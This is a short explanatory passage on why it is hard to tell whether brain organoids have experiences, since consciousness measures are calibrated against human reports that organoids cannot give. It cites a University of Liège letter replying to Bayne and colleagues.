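There is currently no good way to find out whether an organoid has experiences. Researchers have checked complexity measures against people's reports, but an organoid can't give a report, either at the time or afterward. It might have complex activity and feel nothing, or have experiences that accompany a kind of activity not found in a human brain. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from the University of Liège replying to Bayne and colleagues, states the difficulty in its title. Even a convincing sign of experience probably wouldn't show what the experience was like, because researchers learn which activity goes with which experience from people who can say what they are seeing.
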